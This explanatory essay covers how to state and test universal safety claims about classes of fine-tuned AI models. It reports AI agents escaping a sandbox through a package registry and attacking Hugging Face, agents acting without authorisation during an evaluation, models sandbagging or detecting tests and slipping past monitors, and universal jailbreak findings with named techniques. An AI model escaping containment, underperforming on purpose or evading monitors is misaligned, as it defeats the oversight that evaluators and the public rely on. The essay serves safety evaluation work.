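# Universal Safety Claims About Classes of AI Models and How to Establish Them

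## What it means to say that every model in a class is safe

A universal safety claim is a claim that every AI model of a stated kind has a stated safety property. Suppose a company trains a large language model, which learns from vast amounts of text to answer questions and write code. The company then adapts the model into 400 versions for different customers, including a law firm, a chain of clinics and a game studio. If it tells a regulator that all 400 versions are safe, it is making a universal safety claim.

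Those 400 versions make up the *class*, the set of models that the claim covers, and each of them is a *member*. A *counterexample* is a member that someone has shown to be unsafe. As a rough definition for now, a version is unsafe if it can give a malicious user substantial help with a cyberattack. Casper, Mindermann, Galeev and colleagues (2026) use the same ability as an example of a risk that may be unacceptable in *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, a research agenda with more than 100 contributors from 13 countries.

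One model can become 400 because a model is, for practical purposes, a very large file of numbers. Most of these numbers are its *weights*. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare, Prunkl and colleagues, 2026) defines weights as the strengths of the connections inside the network that turns an input into an output. Training repeatedly adjusts the weights using examples. *Fine-tuning* is further training of an existing model on new data. It changes the numbers, so strictly speaking it produces a different model, called a *derivative* of the original. The company's 400 derivatives share an ancestor and probably most of their behaviour, so a test result for one sometimes holds for all of them. But fine-tuning can also add a skill or remove a safeguard, and the ancestor's test results would not show the change.

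The company defined its class by listing the models in it. Other people define theirs with a membership rule, such as "every model that anyone makes by fine-tuning this one", and a class like that includes models that do not exist yet.

### Models, inputs and settings

The claim "None of the 400 is unsafe" explicitly refers only to models, but it also covers every input a model may receive and every setting in which someone uses it. It means that the harm does not follow for any combination of model, input and setting. The company could be right about one of these three and badly wrong about another.

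The range of models is easy to cover here because there are only 400. The range of inputs is much harder. A 100-word request drawn from a vocabulary of 10,000 words can be written in $10^{400}$ ways. Nearly all of these are gibberish, but the sensible ones are still far too many to test. Testers therefore work with samples, and a model's response to one wording is weak evidence about its response to another. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026), a paper on tests in which people attack a model to find its faults, distinguishes "behavioral safety", meaning that the model refuses particular formulations, from "structural safety", meaning that it avoids the harm however someone asks. Attackers have shown that a model can have the first without the second, because a model that refuses a request may comply when they put the same request in the past tense, in another language,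 in code or inside a role-play.

A separate problem is that some inputs are too rare to appear in an evaluation but common enough to appear in use. Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues (2024) call these inputs "black swans" in *Safety Cases*. If one request in a million triggers a failure, a tester who samples 10,000 requests has about a 1% chance of seeing a failure, while a service that answers ten million requests a day will fail about ten times a day.

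The setting also matters, including who uses the model, for what, and with which tools. *Safe for Whom* (2025) criticizes tests that ignore context, arguing that safety depends on the user and the purpose. The law firm's version may require a login and have no internet access. The same weights may be able to do much more with a web browser, a memory and a terminal for running programs, which is why Casper and colleagues want evaluators to record the whole configuration they tested.

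An incident in July 2026 shows that a deployed setting can differ from the one that was tested. OpenAI was running AI agents, systems that act on their own with tools, inside an isolated environment that it had tested and validated. *Safety Is Π1, Provability Is Σ1* (Kang and Kim, 2026) traces the problem to the environment's package registry, its one component with limited internet access. The tests treated the registry as a channel for fetching software, but the deployed registry could also send requests to other servers. The agents got out through it, and about 700 of them went on to attack Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. A perfect score in the tested setting would have given OpenAI little information about the deployed one.

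The setting also includes a period of time. Clymer and colleagues tie any finding of safety to a "deployment window", after which someone has to assess the system again. A system's safety can change because users discover new techniques and some systems keep learning while in use.

### Refuting is cheap and proving is not

Suppose a school caretaker says that every window in the building is shut. One open window would prove him wrong, and anyone walking past could see it. If an inspector tries forty windows and finds them all shut, that proves the claim if an accurate floor plan shows only forty windows. Without the plan, the inspector knows only about the windows already tried, and another one, such as a small window over the boiler room, could be open.

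It is the same with models. One unsafe member refutes the company's claim, and no list of safe members proves it unless the company knows that the list is complete. (Logicians have an exact version of this asymmetry, which Kang and Kim apply to AI.)

The best-known statement of the problem comes from programming. In his Turing Award lecture, *The Humble Programmer*, Dijkstra (1972) said that testing is very good at revealing bugs but "hopelessly inadequate for showing their absence". He gave a hardware example in another lecture, *On the reliability of programs*. A computer at his university multiplied pairs of 27-bit numbers, so it might have to perform any of $2^{54}$ different multiplications. At $2^{14}$ (about 16,000) a second, trying each of them once would take some 30,000 years. The machine would perform a negligible fraction of them in its working life, and any sample could miss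 entire families of awkward cases.

The list of multiplications is finite and we know exactly what is on it, but it is too long to check in full. Kang and Kim point out more generally that a machine with $n$ bits of memory has at most $2^n$ states, so in principle someone could prove a claim about it by checking every state it can reach. Real machines have billions of bits, which allow far too many states to check, so the defender ends up with a partial list either way.

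Hillel Wayne points out in *Testing can show the presence of bugs but not the absence* that Dijkstra knew he was overstating things, and goes through the exceptions. If a program accepts only a few inputs, a tester can try them all. If it accepts infinitely many, the tester can limit the claim to the inputs that matter and have been tried, such as dates within 10,000 years of today. Another option is to divide the inputs into groups, prove that the program handles every input in a group correctly if it handles one correctly, and then test one input from each group.

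All of these carry over to AI models, with varying success. The company can test all 400 versions, so its list of models is complete. But if it gives each version 10,000 prompts, it will have run four million trials and still only sampled the possible inputs. It can also narrow its claim, for instance to the settings it controls. Grouping would save the most work. If the company could prove that the 400 versions fall into ten groups, and that every member of a group is safe if one member is, it could test ten models instead of 400. The versions' common ancestry doesn't prove this.

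A *clean record*, a series of tests in which no failure has appeared, is still some evidence of safety. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a self-driving car that covers a million miles without its test driver having to step in. Its failure rate is probably below one in a million miles, as long as it keeps driving in the same conditions. The paper cautions that other drivers may grow more aggressive around such cars once they are used to them, and the figure may then no longer hold. The record therefore supports only the claim that the car rarely fails in these conditions, which is often the claim a company should have made in the first place, instead of claiming that it does not fail.

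The asymmetry also has a benefit. Wayne argues that a little testing may turn up a real bug, whereas an unfinished proof tends to yield nothing. If the company's regulator doubts the claim about the 400 versions, she can start attacking a few of them right away. If she breaks one, she will know the claim is false, but not how many of the other 399 are unsafe.

### What a model can do, what it tends to do, and how hard anyone has looked

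"Unsafe" can describe a model's *capabilities*, meaning what it can do under given conditions and with a given degree of competence, or its *propensities*, meaning how it tends to behave. One of the 400 versions might be able to write a program that breaks into a network but decline almost every time someone asks. Whether it counts as a counterexample depends on whether the company meant that no version *can* help with an attack or that no version *will*.

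Clymer and colleagues distinguish inability arguments from trustworthiness arguments. An inability argument is that the system could not cause the unacceptable outcome in any realistic setting. A trustworthiness argument is that the system could cause it but reliably will not. A trustworthiness argument might be enough for versions that never leave the company's own servers. It is much weaker once outsiders have the weights, because they can remove the safe behavior by fine-tuning. Casper and colleagues rate filtering the training data, which limits what a model learns, as currently the hardest safeguard to remove after release.

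So claims about capability are sturdier. They are also harder to support, because a model that fails at a task may be unable to do it or may only have had a poor prompt. *Elicitation* is the work of finding out which: testers try better prompts, add tools, or train the model further on the very task that worries them. Clymer and colleagues set out what an inability argument needs:

- A red team, people whose job is to attack the system, identifies ways in which a user or the model itself could bring about the harm, and designs stand-in tasks that anyone following those ways would have to be able to do.
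- The model fails the tasks even after fine-tuning on, for example, human demonstrations of how to do them.
- Fine-tuning of this kind reliably brings out such abilities where they exist.
- The model will stay incapable throughout the deployment window, whatever it learns and however people modify it.
- The red team is about as resourceful as the people who will later try to misuse the model.

Clymer and colleagues single out the last condition as difficult, because users can surround a model with additional software that makes it more effective, and a red team is unlikely to find the best version of that software first. Casper and colleagues say more bluntly that, as of mid-2026, the worst behaviour testers find is typically only a lower bound on the worst that a model could do, and that current tests cannot yet rule out a given harmful capability or behaviour even in a single model. The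 company needs to rule it out in each of 400 models, or in one model with a very good reason to extend that finding to the others.

### Where people make such claims, and how they support them

Few people announce a universal safety claim in so many words. They make it by acting on it:

- Developers let an older model's assessment cover a new one, and the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI relaxes a duty to publish for models that qualify as "similarly safe or safer", according to the *Overview of the Code of Practice*.
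- A developer who publishes a model's weights, which makes it an *open-weight* model, and calls the release safe has made a claim about every derivative that anyone will ever build from it.
- Lawmakers who place duties only on models above a certain amount of *training compute*, the number of arithmetic operations used in training (counted in FLOP, for floating point operations), treat every model below the line as safe enough to exempt.
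- Some researchers propose designs that would be safe by construction, so that anything built to the design would come with its guarantee.

Someone who makes such a claim openly would normally write a *safety case*, which Bengio and colleagues define as a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe in a given operational context. "Acceptably" usually means that the risk is below a numerical limit. Clymer and colleagues mention 0.1% as a possible ceiling on the probability that a developer's whole deployment causes a catastrophe during the deployment window. If the company instead allowed each of its 400 versions a 0.1% chance of catastrophe, and the chances were independent, the probability of at least one catastrophe would be about 33%.

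The argument needs a reason to extend a finding from the cases someone has examined to those nobody has. Dijkstra proposed to stop treating his multiplier as a sealed box and study its structure, until one could say that if certain cases work then "all others must work as well". The available methods differ mainly in how they justify that "must".

Testing can support a claim about every model in a class only through statistics, if at all. The company tests a random sample of models and inputs and infers how common failures can be among the rest. It can also build a *worst-case member*, a version chosen so that, if it is safe, every other version should be. For example, the company could fine-tune its base model for hacking as hard as a well-funded criminal might and see how dangerous the result is. Casper and colleagues list this sort of deliberate retraining for harm among the tests to run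 before anyone releases weights. The inference fails if a criminal fine-tunes the model for hacking more effectively than the company did.

*Comparison* extends the finding from one thoroughly assessed model to others that resemble it. This works only if they resemble it in the respects that matter for the harm. The *threshold* argument is that no model below a certain size could have the dangerous capability, and it is only as good as the link between size and capability.

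*Proof* is the most ambitious route. Dalrymple and colleagues point out that about a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade, and that the rate fell below 0.4% per decade after engineers gained a deeper theoretical understanding of structures. They want something comparable for AI, either a formal proof that a system meets a mathematical specification of safety for all inputs or, failing that, a sound upper bound on the probability of harm. Such a proof would cover all $10^{400}$ requests. But it would hold relative to a mathematical model of the world in which the system acts, and, as Wayne says of software, it would show that the system conforms to the specification, which may itself be wrong. Dijkstra also advises building the system and its proof together, as do Kang and Kim. It is rather late for the company in the example to do this, since its customers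 already have 400 versions.

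## Writing the claim so that it can be checked

A regulator can't check a claim like "Our fine-tuned models are safe" because it leaves open which models it covers, what they are safe from, and where and for how long. The company should settle these points before it tests anything. Otherwise, it can choose whichever reading fits the results.

### Which models

A class usually takes one of these forms:

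| Class | Example | Who can add a member |
|---|---|---|
| A closed list | The 400 versions on the company's servers on 1 October 2026 | Nobody |
| All outputs of a training process | Every model that the company's fine-tuning process produces | The company, each time it runs the process |
| All derivatives of one model | Everything that anyone makes by modifying the base model | Anyone who has the weights |
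| All models under a limit | Every model with less than $10^{26}$ FLOP of training compute | Anyone who can train a model |
| All models of one design | Every model that can process only text | Anyone who follows the design |

Only the list is *closed*, while the other classes are *open*, meaning that they can gain new members. A tester can test every member of a closed class or draw a random sample from all its members. She can do neither with an open class, because she cannot test or sample models that do not exist yet. A claim about an open class therefore has to rest on a reason that would hold for any member.

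Who makes the next member also matters. If the company repeats its usual process on similar data, version 401 will probably resemble the first 400. If the base model's weights are public, the next derivative may come from a criminal who wants a dangerous model and knows how to make one, and then the good record of earlier derivatives is hardly relevant.

A closed class can become open without anyone noticing. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) points out that many AI applications depend on a model that another company maintains and may update without notice. If the list contains names such as "the law firm's assistant", the same name may refer to a different model next month. The list should instead identify each version by a cryptographic hash of its weights, a short code that anyone can compute from the file and that changes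 if even one weight changes.

Membership rules also create borderline cases. Suppose a customer trains a small new model on thousands of answers from the clinics' version. The new model may pick up some of the same skills, but it is not a derivative because the customer has not modified an existing model's weights. A claim about "all derivatives" does not cover it, and people who rely on the claim may not realise that.

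### Which harm, how much of it, and who decides

"Safe" means different things to different engineers. According to *Report on NSF Workshop on Science of Safe AI* (2025), it can mean, for example, type safety (a guard against mixing up kinds of data) in a programming language, an absence of made-up facts in generative AI, or collision avoidance in an autonomous aircraft. So the claim has to specify a harm, and preferably only one. *Policy-Grounded Safety Evaluation of 20 Large Language Models* (2025) covers ten areas of safety, each with its own written policy, and finds that the risk varies substantially between areas as well as between models.

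*Affirmative safety* (2024) proposes that regulators choose the harms and set a numerical limit for each, and that developers must show they stay below those limits. Its illustrative limits include 1 in 100,000 for a major security risk from AI-enabled biological weapons and 1 in 1,000 for an unexpected economic shock from automation.

Such a number is incomplete without a denominator. For a busy service, one failure in 100,000 conversations is a far looser limit than one in 100,000 years. The paper's comparison with nuclear power shows how easily such a figure can be misread. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission wants the risk of death from reactor accidents to stay below 0.1% of certain other risks that Americans already face. That baseline appears in a footnote, and without it the 0.1% limit sounds alarmingly lax.

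If the company wants to limit both capability and propensity, it needs a numerical threshold for each. *Mind the Mitigation Gap*, which looks at four models from 2024, sets thresholds of 60% accuracy on questions about potentially dangerous chemistry and 20% compliance, and calls both figures arbitrary. CSIS's *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners* notes that an obedient model can be dangerous because it obeys a malicious user, so showing that a model does what its user intends is not enough.

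### Absolute, probabilistic and comparative claims

Lee and colleagues reviewed 112 studies and classified the claims made in safety cases. An *absolute* claim is an outright assertion of safety, such as their example that a system is "acceptably safe for document summarisation" in approved business settings. They reasonably regard such a claim as a placeholder for more specific ones. If it means that the system never fails, a single failure refutes it. If "acceptably" allows for some failures, the claim is probabilistic but doesn't specify an acceptable failure rate.

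A *probabilistic* claim supplies the number. Lee and colleagues treat probability as part of the argument for a claim (an estimated risk score of 0.18, say, against an organisation's limit of 0.25), but a checker needs the limit in the claim itself. For a class of models $C$, the claim might be that every member has a failure rate below some limit $\varepsilon$:

$$\text{for every } m \text{ in } C:\quad P_{x \sim D}(m \text{ fails on } x) < \varepsilon$$

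Here $x$ is one trial, and $D$ is the stated distribution from which testers draw trials. The claim covers every model in the class but is probabilistic about inputs. "The average failure rate of our versions is 1 in 1,000" is a far weaker claim. If 396 of the 400 versions never failed and the other four failed one time in ten, the average would be exactly 1 in 1,000, even though four customers would have a dangerous model.

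A *comparative* claim, which Lee and colleagues call "marginal", is that a system is at least as safe as some other system, such as the version before it. This is often easier to test, but it can be true of a dangerous model if the other system is dangerous too. In the studies Lee and colleagues reviewed, people often claimed that a system was no worse than a baseline without establishing how safe the baseline was or setting a numerical limit.

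Any of these claims can carry conditions. A *constrained* claim holds only within stated limits, such as text inputs from authorised employees. An *envelope* claim adds that the system will detect when it leaves its validated conditions, and will then stop or hand over to a human. A *capability-limited* claim rests on something the system cannot do, either because of an outside control, such as a blocked internet connection, or because of the model itself. Lee and colleagues count built-in refusals, along with real inability, as limits of the model itself. This is a problem for claims about derivatives, which may have lost the refusals.

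### Where and when

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue in *AI safety is not a model property* (AI as Normal Technology) that, with a few exceptions, asking whether a model is safe makes sense only if a context is specified. Their main example is phishing. A phishing email mentions an urgent deadline and asks the reader to click on a link, but so do plenty of ordinary emails. The malicious part is the web page behind the link, which the attacker doesn't have to show the model. A model could therefore reliably refuse to write phishing emails only by refusing to write ordinary emails too.

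They find the same pattern in bioterrorism and propaganda. Most of what a would-be bioterrorist needs to ask is about ordinary synthetic biology. A propagandist could use even a model that never produces a falsehood, by having it summarise true stories and adding the misleading context himself. They cite research in which true but misleading content increased vaccine hesitancy 50 times as much as false content did. In each case, harmful and harmless uses can look identical within the conversation, so better training would not enable the model to tell them apart. They conclude that defences against misuse belong mainly outside the model, in things like email scanners.

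Drawing on system safety, a branch of engineering that has dealt with software for decades, Dobbe (2025) argues in *AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms* that safety can only be understood for a whole system, including its operators and the organisation around them. McDermid, Jia and Habli (2025), in *Upstream and Downstream AI Safety*, give the example of a humanoid robot in a care home, which has to limit the force it uses on frail people who may move unexpectedly. If the same robot works in a factory, the most important precaution may be a way for maintenance staff to switch off its autonomy before they approach it.

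There are several good replies. *ai safety is sometimes a model property*, posted in May 2024, argues only that some safety measures work best on the model and others on the system around it, so a blanket rule is unhelpful. A reader of Narayanan and Kapoor's newsletter, then called AI Snake Oil, objected that they had conflated two claims: that a model's properties are not enough to ensure safety, and that a model's properties cannot pose a safety issue. Another reader asked about a model that does something malicious without being asked. Users would like to know that a model won't do this, and whether it will seems to be a fact about the model.

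Narayanan and Kapoor limited their argument mostly to misuse and said it applies less strongly to accidents and to models that game their objectives. Those cases look more important now than they did in 2024. In the attack on Hugging Face, no user had asked the agents to break in, and CSIS describes the incident as an early example of strong capabilities and loss of control multiplying each other's risk. But better isolation would have contained the agents, so the incident supports both their argument and the case against it.

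Some capabilities are dangerous in so many settings that a claim about the model alone is still worth making. If a model could not plan a serious cyberattack whatever tools or help it had, the setting would hardly matter. But a claim that leaves out the setting has to cover every setting, so it is the hardest kind to support. A car industry standard allows engineers to analyse a component without knowing which vehicle it will go into, and McDermid and colleagues report a similar difficulty there. One of them advised on an electric motor that might be fitted at each wheel, on the rear axle with one more at each front wheel, or only at the rear. Analysing all the possible arrangements was more complex than analysing one actual car.

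Small changes in the setting can matter too. *When Context Flips, Safety Breaks* (2026) tests this with pairs of scenarios that are identical except for a final update, which changes the right action. For example, a rule against unlocking a door might no longer apply when the building is on fire. If a model does well on the original scenarios but much worse on the altered ones, it has probably learned a fixed rule, and its good score applies only to situations where that rule is right.

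The period that the claim covers should begin before the model is released. AI Impacts' *Product safety is a poor model for AI governance* criticises treating AI like a car, which someone builds, then checks, then sells. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during an evaluation, so a period that began when customers got access would have begun too late to include the attack.

### Claims that nothing could refute

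A supplier rates a steel rod for a certain load, for a certain time, within a range of temperatures. If the rod bends too far under those conditions, it has failed. Calling the rod "safe" means something because someone has defined failure. If a developer has never said what would count as failure for its model, no test can come out badly, and we learn nothing from a good result. On this argument, the developer's claim of safety is empty rather than false.

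The argument is about whether anyone is in a position to say that a thing is safe, which is a separate question from whether it is safe. It is therefore compatible with two correct points that might be raised as objections: a rod holds the same weight after the supplier loses its certificate, and people talk sensibly about when a grizzly bear is dangerous even though there is no official standard for bears.

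People can recognise many failures without a written definition. Everyone would agree that a model was unsafe if it had wiped out most life on Earth. Testers who try to make a model do something terrible also have a failure in mind, even if they have not written it down, and if skilled testers try hard and cannot produce it, that is some evidence of safety. A harder problem is that a language model has thousands of jobs, rather than one like a rod, so no one can list every way it might do harm. That seems a good reason to make claims about one harm at a time.

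So the argument holds in a narrower form. Anyone who claims that a model is safe in some respect must be able to say what being unsafe in that respect would look like. This doesn't guarantee a good standard, and a model that passes a bad one may still hurt people.

A company can also make a claim empty by building safety into the definition of the class. "All our properly aligned versions are safe" is true whatever happens, because any version that helps a hacker would count as not properly aligned. Lee and colleagues record a form of argument with a similar risk, in which a developer argues that its system follows its safety framework and that no system that follows the framework poses unacceptable risks. The second premise is itself a universal safety claim, about every system ever built under the framework. It has content if an auditor can check each step of the framework without knowing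 how safe the system turned out to be, but not if one of the steps is "pose no unacceptable risk". An outsider should be able to decide whether a model belongs to the class before anyone has seen its test results.

Leaving "unsafe" vague has much the same effect. Suppose a tester gets the game studio's version to write a program that breaks into a network. The company may reply that similar programs were already online, so the help was not "substantial", or that a real network would have been harder to enter. Either reply might be fair, but if the company can decide what counts as unsafe after each failure, it never has to admit a counterexample. The International Electrotechnical Commission avoids this problem by defining its terms with numbers. According to *Affirmative safety*, it calls a failure "incredible" only if its probability is below 1 in 10,000,000.

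### Rewriting the company's claim

Suppose the company keeps all 400 versions on its own servers, and customers log in to use them. It wants to turn "our fine-tuned models are safe" into a claim its regulator can check.

1. It starts with the class: "Each of the 400 versions on our list of 1 October 2026 is safe." The list gives a hash for every version. Version 401 will need a claim of its own.
2. It names one harm: "No version on the list helps anyone to break into a computer network." This leaves out biological weapons and bad legal advice, about which the company may or may not have anything to claim.
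3. It defines a failure. An outside security firm builds a practice network and writes a large bank of break-in tasks, together with the best methods it can find for getting round a model's refusals. One trial is one conversation about one task. The version fails if a tester who follows its instructions exactly gains control of the practice network. Nobody has to decide whether the help was "substantial".
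4. It sets a limit. The company can't honestly promise that no conversation will ever go wrong, so it claims a failure rate below 1 in 1,000 for each version, and not merely on average.
5. It describes the setting: the company's own service, with a login, and with no web browser or terminal for the model.
6. It fixes a period of six months, after which the claim lapses unless someone renews it.

The result is longer and less attractive than the original:

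> Each of the 400 versions on the list of 1 October 2026 has a failure rate below 1 in 1,000 on trials that the outside firm draws at random from its task bank. This claim covers use through the company's own service, without a web browser or terminal, from 1 November 2026 to 30 April 2027.

The outside firm is there because a developer has little reason to build the strongest possible hacking set-up around its own model. Narayanan and Kapoor point out that if the set-up works, the developer will have to admit that it is knowingly releasing something people can use for hacking. They expect third parties to do better, but warn that these also have funders and interests.

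The regulator can now disagree with the company on specific points. She might think that the task bank is too easy, or that 1 in 1,000 is too high because a patient attacker can keep trying. The company could answer that it monitors its service and suspends suspicious accounts. Narayanan and Kapoor consider such detection much easier than building safety into the model, because an investigator can look at hundreds of requests from one account together. If the company relies on that answer, the claim should include the monitoring as part of the setting.

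She may also worry about theft. A stolen copy would no longer run behind the company's login or under its monitoring, so the claim would not cover it. She would need a separate claim about what the versions can do no matter who runs them, which the company would find much harder to support.

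## Searching a model for failures, and what it shows to find none

The outside firm that tests the company's versions will usually learn more, and sooner, by trying to cause a failure than by drawing tasks at random from its bank and counting failures. A single break-in that testers can repeat would refute the company's original claim that all 400 versions are safe.

The rewritten claim allows a failure rate of just under 1 in 1,000, so one bad conversation doesn't refute it, but a method of causing failures that works on most tasks does. If one trial in fifty uses such a method and the model fails in half of those trials, these failures alone bring the rate to 1 in 100, ten times the limit. A *jailbreak* is a way of getting a model to do what its developer trained it to refuse, and a *universal jailbreak* works across a wide range of harmful requests.

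### How hard to search

A search that finds no failures is evidence only about attackers who are no better than the searchers. If the outside firm tries only tricks from an online forum and finds nothing, the regulator can worry a little less about casual attackers, but not about a criminal gang with money, programmers and six months to work.

The EU's Code of Practice requires this. According to a comparison of AI developers by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, elicitation under the Code must be at least state of the art and match both the abilities of likely misusers and the way customers will use the model. The Code's examples include more computing time per answer and *scaffolding*, software around a model that lets it use tools and break a long job into steps.

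Scaffolding, the software around a model, can noticeably change a test result on its own. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, spent two weeks improving the scaffold of one leading model. The model's success rate on a set of hacking tasks rose by nearly 10 percentage points, according to AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* of December 2025. To reach a 25% success rate, AISI's best scaffold needed to process only about 13% as much text as an unoptimised one, so an attacker who has it can get the same result for roughly an eighth of the cost. In a later post, AISI reported that raising the cap on an agent's computing budget also changes its measured capability. A report that a model failed every task is therefore incomplete unless it also states which tools and computing budget the model had.

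Testers also have to decide whether to leave the safeguards on. For its cyber tests, AISI has normally switched off the provider's filters and allowed internet access to find the most that a model can do, which is right for a claim about capability. But the company's claim is about its own service, so the outside firm should test the service as customers will use it, and run a separate test without the filters if the regulator is worried about theft. Strong elicitation is also risky. During one such AISI evaluation in 2026, agents took sustained, unauthorised action against real people and organisations, so the firm's practice network should have no route to the internet.

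Outsiders often can't tell how hard a developer has looked for failures. The Future of Life Institute compared what eight developers disclosed about elicitation for models such as GPT-5 and Llama 4. It found that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had given some account of their methods and the other five had given none. Those five may have done good work without describing it, but a regulator can't give much weight to a clean result without knowing what produced it.

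### What a search can miss

Even a determined tester can choose the wrong prompts. In *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, a preprint from July 2026, Bandana Kaur compared two standard sets of harmful prompts with 9,089 messages real people had sent to chatbots. On two measures, the test prompts resembled one another more than three times as closely as they resembled the real messages. But the real messages came mostly from ordinary users, and attackers' messages may look much more like the tests. Kaur knows of no large public collection of real attacks that would settle the question.

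This matters for the company because its customers use their versions differently. Programmers at the game studio discuss network code all day, so a request for help with a break-in might look like the rest of their work. Testing their version with a one-line request for malware, the kind common in standard test sets, would reveal little about how it handles the disguised request.

A model may also behave differently because it recognises the test, in which case the test reveals little about how it behaves the rest of the time. Researchers call it *sandbagging* when a model deliberately does worse on a test than it could. AISI has confirmed that models can sandbag subtly when told to, including models several generations behind the best. It tried to detect this with an automated monitor that reads what the model writes as it works, and with a probe that looks for signs of sandbagging in the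 model's internal activity. Both became less accurate when AISI moved to a larger model and a more complex task, perhaps because deliberate mistakes look so much like honest ones.

There is less evidence that models sandbag unprompted. AISI ran its monitor over more than 2,700 transcripts of past tests and found none in which a model reasoned about underperforming on purpose. In a few, a model noticed it was being evaluated and acted differently. The result is mildly reassuring about models up to late 2025, but the monitor would have missed a model that sandbagged without writing down its intention.

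Disguising the test is difficult. In April 2026, AISI reported that an agent inside one of its isolated environments had identified the institute by name and inferred the identity of one of its human operators, despite some countermeasures.

### What searches have found

AISI reported in December 2025 that its testers had found universal jailbreaks for "every single system" whose safeguards they tested. (The institute had studied more than 30 systems by then, but that figure covers all its research, not only its work on safeguards.) The effort required varied widely. For two models released six months apart, an expert needed 10 minutes to break the safeguards against biological misuse in one and more than seven hours in the other.

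Later results from 2026 follow the same pattern. The Decoder, a technology news site, reported that AISI took six hours to develop a universal jailbreak for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 that worked on every malicious cyber request OpenAI had supplied. OpenAI then updated its safeguards, but a configuration problem prevented AISI from checking the final version. For the next model, GPT-5.6, AISI found universal cyber jailbreaks in every round of testing up to the launch, according to a summary of OpenAI's documentation by the security company Penligent. Some took only hours, although AISI had extensive "grey-box" access, meaning it could see part of how the system worked. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) describes OpenAI's own automated search for universal jailbreaks, which used more than 700,000 hours of computing on specialised chips.

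Not every search for failures succeeds. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) describes how FAR.AI, a research nonprofit, attacked four leading models under identical conditions. Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol held against every attack. According to the press release, *FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), FAR.AI combined more than 60 publicly documented techniques into 1,000 random attacks and 500 expert-guided ones for each model. It counted an attack as a universal jailbreak if it worked on over three quarters of the harmful requests in an area. The random attacks produced 63 universal jailbreaks for Grok 4.5 and 18 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. The expert-guided attacks, though half as many, brought the totals to 448 and 249.

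FAR.AI failed to break GPT-5.6 Sol, but AISI broke models from the same family in every round. Both results can be right, because FAR.AI recombined known techniques, whereas AISI's experts had inside information and could invent new ones. OpenAI may also have repaired some weaknesses between the two tests. A regulator who read only the FAR.AI result could rightly conclude that the model is well defended against known techniques, but not that nobody could break it.

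### The rule of three

Suppose the outside firm now draws $n$ tasks at random from its bank, tries them on the law firm's version, and sees no failures. If the version's true failure rate is $p$, and the trials are independent, the probability of a clean record is

$$(1-p)^n.$$

The firm wants the highest failure rate that is still reasonably compatible with what it saw. By convention it rules out any rate that would have produced a clean record less than 5% of the time, so it solves $(1-p)^n = 0.05$. Taking logarithms gives $n\ln(1-p) = \ln 0.05 \approx -3.00$. For small $p$, $\ln(1-p)$ is very close to $-p$, and so

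$$p \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

This is the *rule of three*, which Kaur credits to a 1983 paper by Hanley and Lippman-Hand. With no failures in $n$ independent trials, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is about $3/n$. The table shows this bound for several test sizes, along with the chance that a version with a true failure rate of 1 in 1,000 would show no failures.

| Clean trials | 95% upper bound on the failure rate | Chance of a clean record if the true rate is 1 in 1,000 |
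|---|---|---|
| 250 | 1.2% | 78% |
| 520 | 0.57% | 59% |
| 2,100 | 0.14% | 12% |
| 5,000 | 0.06% | 0.7% |
| 10,000 | 0.03% | 0.005% |

Kaur found that the largest of eight well-known test suites had 2,100 prompts. To support a claimed failure rate below 1 in 1,000, a firm needs 2,995 trials of the model version without a failure. If it sees exactly one failure, it needs about 4,750 trials in total. It should choose the number of trials in advance, because these bounds don't hold if the tester stops when the results look good.

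The 95% means that a version with a failure rate above the bound would have passed less than 5% of the time. This doesn't make it 95% likely that the failure rate is below the bound, because that probability would depend on what the firm believed beforehand.

The rule also assumes that the scorer catches every failure. If it catches only half of them, the bound doubles. AISI's search for sandbagging found no cases in 2,700 transcripts, which gives a bound of about 0.1%, but only for cases that the monitor would have caught. Nobody knows what share of sandbagging that is.

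Then there is the question of what counts as one trial. Test writers often produce many prompts from one template, and a model that refuses one of them will probably refuse its siblings. Kaur applies a standard correction from survey research. If prompts come in families of size $m$, and $\rho$ is the correlation between results within a family, then $n$ prompts are worth roughly

$$\frac{n}{1+(m-1)\rho}$$

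independent ones. With families of ten and a correlation of only 0.1, 520 prompts are worth about 274. Kaur also cites a 2023 document in which Anthropic reported harmful responses to 4 out of 328 prompts for its model Claude 2. Anthropic had sampled five responses to each prompt. Users receive responses, but the document doesn't report how many of the 1,640 responses were harmful, so readers can't work out the rate that users would experience.

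### How much a clean record should change the regulator's mind

The regulator has a bound, but she may still want to know how far to revise her opinion of the version. Kaur's preprint addresses this with a *likelihood ratio*, which compares how probable a result is under two hypotheses. Kaur works for a security vendor, APIsec, which could benefit from the preprint's conclusion that skilled attacks are worth more than routine testing, but the algebra is short and anyone can check it.

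One hypothesis is that the version has a worrying failure rate $p$. The other is that its rate is half that, since developers' safety reports often announce a 50% improvement. After $n$ clean trials, the likelihood ratio is

$$\Lambda = \left(\frac{1-p}{1-p/2}\right)^n,$$

and the regulator multiplies her odds on the worrying hypothesis by it. Take 520 prompts, the size of a popular test set called AdvBench. If the worrying rate is 1%, $\Lambda$ is about 0.07, and a regulator who thought the two hypotheses equally likely should now give the worrying one a probability of about 7%. If the worrying rate is 0.1%, $\Lambda$ is 0.77 and her probability only falls from 50% to 44%. She has seen the same clean record in both cases, but it means much less when the harm is rare, because even the worse version would probably have passed.

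Kaur calculates that a clean record over 520 trials is 1.4 times as much evidence against a 1% failure rate as a record with one failure. Both are evidence against that rate because a version that failed 1% of the time would fail about five times in 520 trials. But if the company had claimed that the version never fails, a single failure would refute the claim, and no number of successful trials could outweigh it.

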